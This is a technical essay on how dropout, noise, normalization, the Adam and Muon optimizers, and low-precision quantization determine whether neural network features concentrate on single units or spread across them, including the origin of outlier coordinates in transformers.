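Dropout keeps each unit with probability q and usually divides the surviving activations by q, so a unit with activation hᵢ outputs hᵢ/q with probability q and zero otherwise. Its average output is still hᵢ. Its average squared output is hᵢ²/q, so its variance is hᵢ²/q − hᵢ² = hᵢ²(1 − q)/q.

Suppose the next layer computes y = Σwᵢhᵢ. Dropout acts on each unit independently, so the variances add up:

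added variance = ((1 − q)/q) Σhᵢ²wᵢ²

If training minimizes the squared error in y, the average loss is the loss without dropout plus this variance. For a linear readout, dropout therefore acts exactly like a penalty that depends on the activations.

When q = 0.5, the first factor is 1. If one unit carries a feature with the value 1, using an activation and a weight of 1, the added variance is 1. If four units carry it, each with an activation and a weight of ½, each contributes ¼ to y and the added variance is 4 × (¼)² = 0.25. With k units sharing the feature equally, it is 1/k. The activation vector has length 1 in every case, but because the weights equal the activations, the added variance is the sum of the activations' fourth powers, which shrinks as more units share the feature.

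Rescaling doesn't reduce this penalty. Halving the activations and doubling the weights would halve an L1 penalty on the activations, but it wouldn't change the products hᵢwᵢ, so the added variance would stay the same.

### When spreading helps

That example has one feature and more units than it needs. When two features already fill two units, spreading them does not reduce the total variance. Suppose x = 1 and y = 0. In the aligned code, dropout with q = 0.5 adds a variance of 1 to the estimate of x and none to the estimate of y. In the code turned by 45 degrees, it adds 0.5 to each, so the total is the same.

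In a full layer like this one, with both features equally important, the total variance that dropout adds is the sum of the squared activations. Dropout therefore favours alignment, as the L2 penalty does, if activations can't be negative and the turned code needs a baseline.

Dropout rewards redundancy, but a network with units to spare can provide it without mixing features, by spreading each feature over several units that represent only that feature. With eight units for two features, giving each feature four units of its own cuts the added variance to a quarter, exactly as much as spreading both features over all eight.

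Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout favours units with several meanings. In a code without redundancy, each dropout layer erases a fraction D of the information, so N layers leave (1 − D)ᴺ of it. At a dropout rate of 10%, ten layers leave 35%. If the code spreads features redundantly over units, the network can recover what a layer erases. Copying features would also allow recovery, but coding theory offers schemes that need fewer units because each unit carries part of several messages. The argument for units with several meanings is therefore strongest when units are scarce.

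If redundancy takes up room, dropout should also reduce the number of features a small network represents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports such a reduction in networks with 16 to 128 hidden units that learned three tasks, each of which required judging whether the number of 1s among four bits was odd or even. Raising the dropout rate steadily lowered the estimated number of features, by up to 50%. The drop was sharp in narrow networks and milder in wide ones, as one would expect if redundant copies leave less space for other features. However, the estimate doesn't directly show how many units carry each feature.

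### Noise that doesn't work like dropout

Suppose every unit receives independent Gaussian noise with the same variance σ². This adds variance σ²Σwᵢ² to y, which depends only on the length of the weight vector. Rotating the code therefore doesn't change the added variance, and in the four-unit example it is σ² whether one unit carries the feature or four do. This assumes that the activation vector has a fixed length. Otherwise the network can make the noise negligible by enlarging its activations and shrinking the weights that read them.

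If some units are noisier than others, the added variance is Σσᵢ²wᵢ². The axes then matter, because the network performs better if it puts important features on less noisy units.

Noise can also grow more slowly with activity than dropout noise does. In the cortex, the variance of a neuron's spike count across repeats of the same stimulus is often roughly proportional to its average. If the variance of each unit's output equals its activation, the variance added to y is Σhᵢwᵢ².

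The table compares one unit with four, first with the length of the activation vector held fixed and then with total activity held fixed, which is closer to fixing the number of spikes. In every case the weights recover a value of 1.

| Noise on each unit | One unit | Four units at ½ (same length) | Four units at ¼ (same total activity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, q = 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance equal to activation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
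| Gaussian, variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The middle row is the closest to neural variability. With a fixed budget of spikes, this noise is the same whether one neuron fires eight times or four neurons fire twice each, so it gives no reason either to concentrate a feature or to spread it. (The calculation treats the neurons' noise as independent. Fluctuations that neurons share don't average out when a later neuron adds up their spikes.)

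Synaptic failures also belong nearer the middle row, despite their apparent similarity to dropout. Only about a quarter of a neuron's terminals release transmitter after a spike, but each synapse succeeds or fails separately for each spike, whereas dropout removes a unit's whole activation at once. Over many spikes, the variance from synaptic failures therefore grows in proportion to the number of spikes, not to its square.

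### Noise that aligns units with principal components

Variational autoencoders, the compressing networks that Whittington and colleagues used in one of their tests, add Gaussian noise to their compressed units. For each input, the encoder outputs an average μ and a variance σ² for every unit. The decoder then has to reconstruct the input from the noisy values. The loss includes a term that charges for making a unit less noisy:

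½Σ(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1)

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, asked why individual units in variational autoencoders often line up with recognisable properties of images. They traced this to the noise, which programmers make independent across units, probably because that simplifies the computation. The encoder can adjust how noisy each unit is but can't correlate the noise between units. This restriction makes the objective depend on the choice of axes, which the idealized objective doesn't.

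The worked example has two units, x and y, and a decoder that outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If x and y have noise variances a and b, the noise adds an expected squared error of 50a + 3b, where 50 and 3 are the sums of the squared weights on x and y. When the noise is small, the penalty for low noise roughly fixes the product of the variances. If ab = 1, the error is lowest when 50a = 3b, where it equals 2√150, or about 24.5. The network gives x much less noise than y because x has more influence on the output.

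If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to compensate, the error becomes 30.5a + 22.5b. Its minimum is about 52.4, more than twice as high as before the rotation. Each rotated unit has a fairly large influence, so the network can't save on precision by leaving one noisy. In general, the error is lowest when the units' effects on the output are at right angles. In a linear network, the units then align with the data's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. In a nonlinear network, the result holds only for small changes around each input.

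The researchers tested the explanation by training a version whose noise could align with any direction, including diagonals. For two of the datasets, they took values of two factors from a square and embedded them in more dimensions with a linear or nonlinear map. A third, dSprites, contains images of simple shapes. The table gives the average score for how well single units matched single factors, where 1 is a perfect match.

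| Network | Linear data | Nonlinear data | dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on each unit (β-VAE) | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Noise in any direction | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| No noise | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

Noise alone evidently didn't produce the alignment, since the networks that could set the direction of the noise did no better overall than those without noise. The scores for the nonlinear data varied a lot between runs, but independent noise scored better on every dataset on a separate measure of whether the units' effects were at right angles.

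This mechanism gives units distinct roles without penalizing activity more on one axis than on another. The only loss term that directly penalizes activity is Σμᵢ², which rotation doesn't change. If two perpendicular features influence the output equally, rotating the code leaves the error the same, so the noise doesn't favour the aligned code. A principal component may also blend several meaningful properties. Rolínek and colleagues note that their mechanism doesn't directly encourage a code to separate independent factors, which is why later versions of these autoencoders add terms for that purpose.

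### Sparse activity from noisy inputs

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, instead added equal Gaussian noise to a network's inputs and trained it to reconstruct the clean originals. Their main network had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units and no penalty on activity. As they raised the noise, fewer units were active for each input.

The input noise has no preferred axes, but the ReLU does, because it acts on each unit separately. A unit far below its threshold blocks almost all the noise, while an active one passes it on. If the noise reaching a unit has a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared change in the unit's output is 0.96 when its input without noise is 2, and about 0.006 when that input is −2. It therefore works best for each unit to be well below its threshold for most inputs and well above it for a few. The trained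 networks achieved this by learning negative biases, along with weights that make units respond strongly to particular patterns.

An older approximation, which holds only for very weak noise, treats training with noise as a penalty on how sensitive the outputs are to the inputs. Bricken and colleagues found that this penalty alone didn't make activity sparse, and that the activation function also mattered. ReLU, GELU and the similar ELU generally led to sparse activity, but the S-shaped tanh and sigmoid didn't. Those two functions also block noise where they are flat, but they are flat at both ends of their range, so strong activity can block noise too.

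When the researchers trained the network on small colour photographs, many units became edge or spot detectors, much like neurons in the early visual system. An L1 penalty with fixed weight lengths produced edge detectors but no spot detectors. The researchers compared the units with real neurons by eye.

They also trained small GPT-2 language models with three blocks, adding noise before each feed-forward layer and later removing it. At a noise level of 3, the share of active units fell from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. Activity stayed sparse after the noise was removed, with no significant loss in performance. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%, and the apparent sparsity came from units that never activated. When they added noise at a deeper layer of a three-layer network,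 the network enlarged the preceding weights until the noise had little effect.

Input noise and dropout push activity in different directions because they act at different points. Dropout disturbs a unit's output in proportion to its activation, so sharing the signal among units reduces the disturbance. Input noise is added before the ReLU, so units can block it by staying inactive.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that brain activity may be sparse mainly because sparsity helps handle noise, with energy savings as an added benefit. Their experiments show that noise is enough to produce sparse activity in some artificial networks, which makes sparse firing weaker evidence for the energy explanation. The experiments don't show whether noise or energy matters more in brains, where some noise depends on neural activity, as the researchers acknowledge. Sparse activity also doesn't imply that each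 unit has one meaning, as Attwell and Laughlin's two-out-of-15 code illustrates.

### How concentration can leave units with several meanings

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows with theory and experiments that a pressure to put each feature on a single unit can also put two features on the same unit, even when the network has enough units for every feature. It finds that both regularization and noise in the units can cause this.

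Random initial weights link each feature slightly more strongly to one unit than to the rest. Learning tends to enlarge weights in proportion to their size, while an L1 penalty on activations pulls them all down by about the same amount, so the strongest link grows and the others shrink to zero. If two unrelated features start with their strongest links to the same unit, that unit may continue to represent both.

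With m units, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting on the same unit. For 256 features and 4,096 units, about eight of the 32,640 pairs of features will share a starting unit, even though the layer has 16 units per feature. In about half of these pairs, the two features push the unit in opposite directions, so a ReLU at the output can separate them, as in the toy model that stored x − y in one unit. If the two features rarely occur together, moving either one to another unit would reduce the loss very little.

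Here noise helps to produce units with several meanings by concentrating features, whereas in Marshall and Kirchner's account it does so by spreading them. Equal Gaussian noise couldn't concentrate features on units by itself in a linear layer, because it is the same in every direction. A different kind of noise, or something else in the network, has to break the symmetry.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that finding a unit that responds to several features doesn't reveal whether the layer was short of units. Showing that requires finding that a decoder can recover more features than the layer has units. The survey also notes that Lecomte and colleagues established their mechanism in simplified settings, although they observed it in trained models as well. It remains unclear how many of the mixed units in a large language model arose this way.

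### Dropout in language models

Most pretraining of large language models no longer uses dropout, so dropout doesn't affect the features those models learn in pretraining. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 with a rate of 50%. The language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, from 2018 to 2020, used 10%. Developers of recent open models such as LLaMA don't report using any.

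Developers lowered the dropout rate before they abandoned dropout, and the lower rate weakened the pressure. The factor (1 − q)/q, where q is the probability of keeping a unit, is 1 at a dropout rate of 50% and 0.11 at 10%. The same activations and weights therefore incur a ninth of the penalty at 10% that they do at 50%.

Dropout was meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples. Large language models typically see each piece of text only once during pretraining, so they overfit little. Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps by training BERT and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) at different dropout rates. The models without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Models that used dropout only for the first 35% of training also did worse than those that never used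 it.

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs that dropout spreads knowledge more widely through a model, by trying to change facts stored in the BERT models with two editing methods. One, which adjusts weights using gradients, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. The other, which edits internal activations, worked equally well with or without dropout. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which are harder to change together. This fits the variance calculation, but ease of editing is only an indirect measure of how widely a fact is stored, and they didn't count the units that carried each fact.

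The largest models in these experiments were small by current standards, and developers of leading closed models publish few details of their training. Still, the reason for omitting dropout and the direction of the results should apply to larger models trained on their data only once. Dropout is more likely to affect these models during fine-tuning, when training often repeats a smaller dataset. Liu and colleagues used dropout during fine-tuning, including for the models they had pretrained without it.

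## Normalization and the optimizer: tracing outlier coordinates in trained transformers

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Tim Dettmers drew attention to these outlier coordinates in 2022, and engineers care about them because they make activations hard to store in few bits. They are also a puzzle. By the rotation argument, the residual stream has no special axes, so features should spread over all its coordinates. Dropout probably doesn't explain the outliers either, since it is little used in pretraining today.

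In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced an outlier at least once over 128 passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

### The kurtosis test

A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. They calculated the kurtosis of the 1,280 entries in each token's activation vector, then averaged it over many tokens.

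If the axes are arbitrary, the kurtosis should be 3. A standard way to pick a random direction is to draw each coordinate independently from the same bell curve and then rescale the vector, so the entries of a feature that points in a random direction look like draws from a bell curve. An activation vector is a sum of such features, each multiplied by its strength. A sum of independent bell-curve draws also follows a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3.

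The kurtosis of the trained model's vectors was far above 3. Applying a random rotation to them lowered it to almost exactly 3, as the argument predicts.

A high kurtosis is good evidence of special axes, but it is a poor measure of how many features line up with them. Suppose one coordinate has the value 20 and the other 1,279 are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The kurtosis is then about 74, even though all but one of the coordinates look as they would if the axes were arbitrary.

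### Ruling out normalization and rounding

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the outliers because it subtracts the mean and gives each coordinate its own gain. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version that treats all directions alike, with no mean subtraction and a single gain for the whole vector. The model predicted text just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so the outliers didn't depend on how LayerNorm treats the axes.

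Rounding was another possible cause of the outlier coordinates. Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might avoid this loss by keeping features of different sizes on different coordinates.

With the new normalization, the researchers could test this by randomly rotating the finished model's stream and adjusting the weights to match. In exact arithmetic this doesn't change the model's output, so any increase in loss had to come from rounding. The rotations raised the loss on average, but by much less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds. The finished model evidently didn't need its large values to be on particular coordinates.

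Rounding might still have affected the gradients during training, so Elhage and colleagues also trained two models with fixed random rotations. In one, all layers shared the same rotation, so they computed on one set of axes but read from and wrote to the residual stream on another. In the other, each read and each write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, apart from slight differences during roughly the first billion tokens.

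The stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in both models. But on the layers' own axes, just before the feed-forward layers, the shared-rotation model's activations had tails about as heavy as an ordinary model's. The model with independent rotations had only small tails there, mostly in early layers.

This is strong evidence against rounding as the cause. The layers' outputs are added together on the stream's axes, so rounding in those sums should have produced outliers there. Instead, the outliers appeared on the axes of the layers' weights, and only when the layers shared those axes. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the Adam optimizer was the most likely remaining cause, but they didn't test this directly.

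### Why Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient, and changes the weight by

−ηm/(√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m/√v is 1 or −1 for every weight, so all the weights move the same distance whatever the size of their gradients.

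Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. Gradient descent changes them by (−0.3, −0.1), and Adam changes them by (−0.1, −0.1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent takes the step (−0.14, −0.28), which rotates back to its original step. Adam again takes the step (−0.1, −0.1), which rotates back to (−0.14, 0). So Adam changes both weights equally on one set of axes and only the first weight on the other, although the loss and the starting point are the same.

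Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient entry. Squaring the entries and then rotating the gradient gives a different result from rotating it first. Adam behaves the same way after a change of coordinates only if the change just reorders entries and flips their signs. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. An L1 penalty on activations has the same symmetries, although Adam adds no such penalty.

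Singh then measured how much this matters in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. Rotating an attention head's query and key matrices, which it uses to compare tokens, in the same way leaves its output unchanged. Singh trained pairs of networks that initially differed only by such rotations, using the same data in the same order. Under plain gradient descent, the two networks continued to match, apart from rounding error. Under Adam, their outputs differed after one step, and the difference was about 10,000 times that between two networks whose initial weights differed by a tiny random amount. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under a version of Adam that divides all updates by one shared number, the pairs continued to match.

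Dependence on the axes doesn't immediately create outliers. *Sliding Networks* (2026) analyzes a very simple network whose coordinates start as draws from a normal distribution. With the stabilizing constant set to zero, Adam's first step moves every coordinate up or down by exactly the learning rate, η. The resulting distribution is no longer normal, but its kurtosis is slightly below the normal value of 3 because every coordinate moves the same distance.

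Outliers require some coordinates to keep growing, and Adam makes this easier. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves as fast as one whose gradient is always 1, so a small but consistent gradient can have a large effect over time. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) measured this effect in Pythia models in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. For the weights that write to the largest coordinates, the raw gradient gave a relative growth rate of about 10⁻⁴, far too little to overcome a weight decay of 10⁻². After Adam's rescaling, the growth rate exceeded the decay for these weights but stayed near zero for randomly chosen coordinates.

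This explains how outliers can persist but not why particular coordinates do. Among the large coordinates, McClendon and colleagues found no clear difference in the rescaled push between those that stayed large and those that later collapsed.

### Replacing Adam

The direct test is to train the same model with another optimizer. *S2D* (2026) cites a comparison in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam but stayed much lower under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on small batches.

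*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a fuller set of comparisons and introduces an optimizer, OrthoAdam, to isolate the effect. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, calculates Adam's averages and step on the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. This is the second calculation in the two-weight example, with a random rotation instead of the 45-degree one. It keeps Adam's rescaling but no longer applies it along the axes of the weights.

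They also changed the softmax function in attention. In an ordinary attention head, softmax assigns each available token a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, and it usually goes to the first token, where the most extreme activations also occur. The modified softmax lets the weights add up to less than 1.

The table gives results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures errors in predicting text, and lower is better. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps.

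| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | Modified | 230 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Single | Modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | Modified | 71 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Single | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 381 | 26.7 |
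| OrthoAdam | Single | Ordinary | 323 | 27.3 |

Like Adam, RMSProp scales each gradient using a running average of its square, but it doesn't average the gradients themselves. It still produced outliers. SGD and OrthoAdam nearly eliminated them when the other two changes were in place. The result also held at 1.4 billion parameters. With Adam and ordinary softmax, the model's kurtosis was 1,657 at the first token and 352 elsewhere. With OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, it was about 3 everywhere, and perplexity was 13.3 instead of 13.4. So Adam's choice of axes causes outliers, and a model can predict text just as well without them.

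### More than one cause

The last two rows of the table show that OrthoAdam didn't prevent outliers when each coordinate had its own gain or when the model used ordinary softmax. In a Llama-style model of the same size, switching to OrthoAdam without changing the softmax had almost no effect on kurtosis.

Each normalization gain acts on a single coordinate, so it is easy to see how the gains could cause outliers. Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains while still training with Adam, and the outliers remained. This shows that the gains aren't necessary for outliers, but they could still be one of several causes that can each produce outliers without the others.

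Softmax's effect on outlier coordinates is harder to explain, because softmax acts across tokens and rotating the residual stream doesn't affect it. It might lead a model to make the first token's activation vector very long, but the coordinates of a long vector in a random direction still have a kurtosis of 3. Something else must concentrate that length in a few coordinates, and the comparison doesn't show what.

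Normalization may also contribute to outliers without learned gains. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found outliers with every kind of normalization they tried, and the highest kurtosis came from a version with no learned gains. They removed the normalization layers that precede attention and feed-forward layers. To keep training stable, they scaled down each layer's output and normalized only the vectors that attention heads compare. At 1.2 billion parameters, the new model matched the ordinary one's perplexity of 13.9, and its kurtosis never rose much above 20. The ordinary model's peak was more than 100 times higher in some layers.

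He and colleagues explain this by connecting kurtosis to how similar the activation vectors of different inputs are. Their version of kurtosis, K, first averages each coordinate's squared value over the inputs. It ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the number of coordinates, when one dominates. For n inputs and d coordinates, with activations scaled so that the average square is 1,

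n²dK + C = S

S adds up the squared dot products between inputs' vectors, so it grows as the vectors become more alike. C similarly measures how much different coordinates vary together. If two inputs both have the vector (√2, 0), K = 2, C = 0 and S = 16. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees to (1, 1), K falls to 1 and C rises to 8, but S is still 16.

When a model's activation vectors become more alike, S rises, and either a few coordinates must become large or different coordinates must become more correlated. The architecture can therefore affect how large S becomes, while the optimizer affects how S divides between the two terms. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam pushes S into K, while SOAP, an optimizer that rotates the gradient to suit the data before rescaling it, moves more of S into C. The paper's proof covers the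 main terms in one small update, not a whole training run.

### Muon and other matrix-level optimizers

Some newer optimizers, of which Muon is the best known, treat the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. Muon averages gradients over recent steps and writes the result as RΛQᵀ, the same product of rotations and a diagonal matrix that Bird used to simplify weights. It then replaces the nonzero entries of Λ with 1 and uses approximately RQᵀ as the update. Rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way, so Muon has no preferred axes. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a variant of Muon trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, though Adam remains the dominant optimizer for large language models.

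If Adam were the only cause, switching to Muon should remove the outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style models trained on 100 billion tokens. Because Muon users normally keep Adam for the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, Park and colleagues added a trainable matrix after the embeddings and another before the output to mix the coordinates. They also replaced the separate normalization gains with a single one.

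| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 |
| Muon for everything, including the embeddings | 361 | 11.7 |
| Muon with just one of the other two changes | 67 or 703 | 11.2 or 12.3 |
| Muon with both other changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Muon alone hardly reduced the outliers, but the full combination eliminated them. Excess kurtosis stayed near zero when the researchers extended training to a trillion tokens. They suggest that outliers formed at any one point in the network spread to the rest. That would explain why so many attempts to remove a single cause have failed.

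Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest activation in a vector to the median one. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, although both are matrix-level optimizers with no preferred axes, as Singh proves for Shampoo. The Shampoo result contrasts with an earlier finding by Singh and colleagues that optimizers of this general kind reduce outliers. Vlassis and colleagues changed only the optimizer, so axis-dependent parts elsewhere in the model may have produced Shampoo's outliers. Raising the learning rate also increased the ratio for every optimizer.

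The choice of optimizer probably matters less once a model has outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon in fine-tuning and found only slightly lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four benchmarks.

### Large values without a charge for activity

Adam meets two of the four conditions for an analogue of the brain's energy cost, because it depends on the choice of axes and affects training. But it changes the size of weight updates without adding anything to the loss, so it doesn't penalize large activations more than small ones.

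Large values face especially little penalty in the residual stream. McClendon and colleagues point out that each layer normalizes the stream before processing it, so making the whole vector longer has little effect on what the next layer computes. The main force against growth is weight decay, which penalizes large weights rather than activity itself. When they removed weight decay from a small model partway through training, typical activations kept growing instead of shrinking. The largest activation's peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling λ roughly halved the peak.

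The outliers also do not appear to be features that each align with a single coordinate. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained with different random seeds. No coordinate was among the three largest in more than one version. In the version they followed through training, the three largest coordinates had stopped changing by about step 4,000 of 143,000, and they were the same for ten unrelated passages of text. Kaul and colleagues likewise suspect that outlier coordinates are a by-product of the optimizer and do not represent anything in the input, since the same ones are large whatever the text.

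Outlier coordinates may still do something useful. The first token receives gradients from every later token that attends to it, and normalization shrinks those gradients in proportion to the length of the token's activation vector. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient changed by the amount expected from the vector's overall length, whichever coordinate they removed. Shrinking the gradients therefore requires a long vector, but its length doesn't have to be concentrated in a few coordinates. Removing the three largest coordinates together also reduced attention to the first token by 0.08, while removing any one of them reduced it by at most 0.015.

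Park and colleagues' model had no outliers but still concentrated attention on the first token, so even that behaviour doesn't require outliers. *S2D* argues more generally that the directions behind outliers carry meaning, but that the outliers' extreme size is mostly a by-product of training. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) provides some support. Two of its models had almost the same perplexity, 10.1 and 10.2, but their largest activations were 3,818 and 2,723.

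Guda distinguishes axes that merely look unusual from directions that affect what a model does. He scrambled the directions along which activations varied most from prompt to prompt, after setting aside the direction of the predicted token. This changed the first output token for 64% of prompts. Scrambling 12 random directions typically did not change the output until about 23 tokens in, though those directions also carried less of the variation. Outlier coordinates are large but vary little between inputs, so their size is a poor guide to how much information they carry.

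A neuron that behaved like an outlier coordinate would fire at a very high rate whatever the animal saw. It would use a great deal of energy and carry almost no information, whereas an energy penalty on spikes should produce the opposite. Adam might still align some ordinary features with single coordinates, but kurtosis can't show whether it does, because a few extreme values can determine the result. A better test would exclude the outliers and compare how widely individual features spread over the remaining coordinates in models trained with Adam and with OrthoAdam.

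## Low-precision arithmetic: rounding error and the spreading of activations

Outlier coordinates do little harm when a model computes with 16 or 32 bits per number, but they become a problem under quantization, when engineers use 8 or 4 bits to save memory, time and energy. With so few bits, a chip has to round every activation to a coarse grid of values. The rounding error depends on the activations and on the choice of axes, so it could act as an activation cost. But the error tends to be lowest when activations have similar sizes, so it usually favours spreading activity across coordinates, whereas a cost on spikes favours concentrating it in a few neurons.

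### How one large value coarsens the rest

The numbers in a group usually share one scale. To store them as 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, the system divides the group's largest absolute value by 127 to get a step size, then rounds each number to the nearest multiple of that step.

Suppose the activations are (60, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1). The step is 60/127, or about 0.47. Anything smaller than half a step rounds to zero, so the stored vector is (60, 0, 0, 0). Without the outlier, the largest value would be 0.2 and the step would be 300 times smaller. With four bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, so the outlier would make the step 8.6.

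We can reduce the rounding error by rotating the vector so that all four coordinates share the large value. A Hadamard matrix does this with additions, subtractions and one rescaling. For four numbers a, b, c and d, it computes (a + b + c + d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2 and two similar sums. Here the result is (30.05, 29.75, 30.15, 30.05). The largest value roughly halves, so the step does too, to 0.24. Rounding and then rotating back gives (60.06, 0.24, −0.24, 0.24). This roughly preserves the small values and reduces the total squared error from 0.09 to 0.026.

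The benefit of rotation grows with the number of coordinates. When a lone value of 60 is spread over 4,096 coordinates, it contributes less than 1 to each. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, describes this effect using the ratio of a vector's largest value to its typical one. For d coordinates, this ratio is about √d in the worst case, and a random Hadamard rotation reduces it to the order of √(log d).

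The rotated numbers in the example are also all close to 30. A system that stores this common offset separately needs to round only the small differences from it, using a rounding step of about 0.002. *OffQ* (2026) uses a specialized rotation to turn outliers into such shared offsets.

### Why a shared scale favours spreading

If the numbers fall at random between grid points, rounding with step s adds an average squared error of s²/12 to each. For 8-bit integers s is the largest activation divided by 127, so the total error over d coordinates is

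d × (largest activation)² / (12 × 127²)

This works much like the penalty on the largest activation, which favours spreading. If the length of the activation vector is fixed, sharing a feature equally among four units cuts the error to a quarter.

The formula fails for activations of exactly zero, because zero is always on the grid. A code with one strongly active unit and the rest at zero, such as (60, 0, 0, 0), therefore has no rounding error. ReLU makes such codes possible. The error is high when a large activation shares a scale with small activations that carry information.

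The preference for spreading also comes from the shared scale, not from rounding itself. Jokar contrasts the shared scale with older compression methods, such as those behind JPEG images, which can give some coordinates more bits than others. Those methods work best when a few coordinates hold most of the signal, because the others then need few bits.

Suppose two independent coordinates follow bell curves with variances of 16 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives both a variance of 8.5. The table shows how the rotation changes the rounding error under three arrangements, assuming a fairly fine grid. Within each row, the numbers are proportional to the error.

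| Arrangement | Aligned | Turned | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits divided freely between coordinates | 4 | 8.5 | Concentrating |
| Equal bits, a separate scale for each coordinate | 8.5 | 8.5 | Neither |
| Equal bits, one shared scale | about 16 | about 8.5 | Spreading |

If bits can be divided freely among the activations, the rounding error depends on the geometric mean of their variances, which is lowest when the variances are unequal. If each activation has its own scale, the error depends on the ordinary mean of the variances, which rotation doesn't change. If the activations share a scale, the error depends mostly on the larger variance. Low-precision language models generally use shared scales because the chip's matrix circuits need numbers in a uniform format.

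### Smaller groups and floating-point numbers

Newer formats reduce the advantage of spreading activations, partly because fewer numbers share a scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from Nvidia, compares two 4-bit formats. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share a scale, which must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share a more precise scale, so an outlier makes rounding coarser for only 15 others.

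Both formats also use floating-point numbers, which are spaced more closely near zero. Before scaling, the available magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the scale maps 60 to 6, magnitudes below 2.5 round to zero, whereas with 4-bit integers those below 4.3 would.

With eight bits, the difference is much larger. A common 8-bit floating-point format uses four bits for the exponent and three for the digits. In the example, its step around 0.2 is 0.017 instead of 0.47, so rounding barely changes the three small values. Rotation does harm here because the four rotated values lie where the grid is coarse and all round to the same number, so rotating back gives (60.3, 0, 0, 0).

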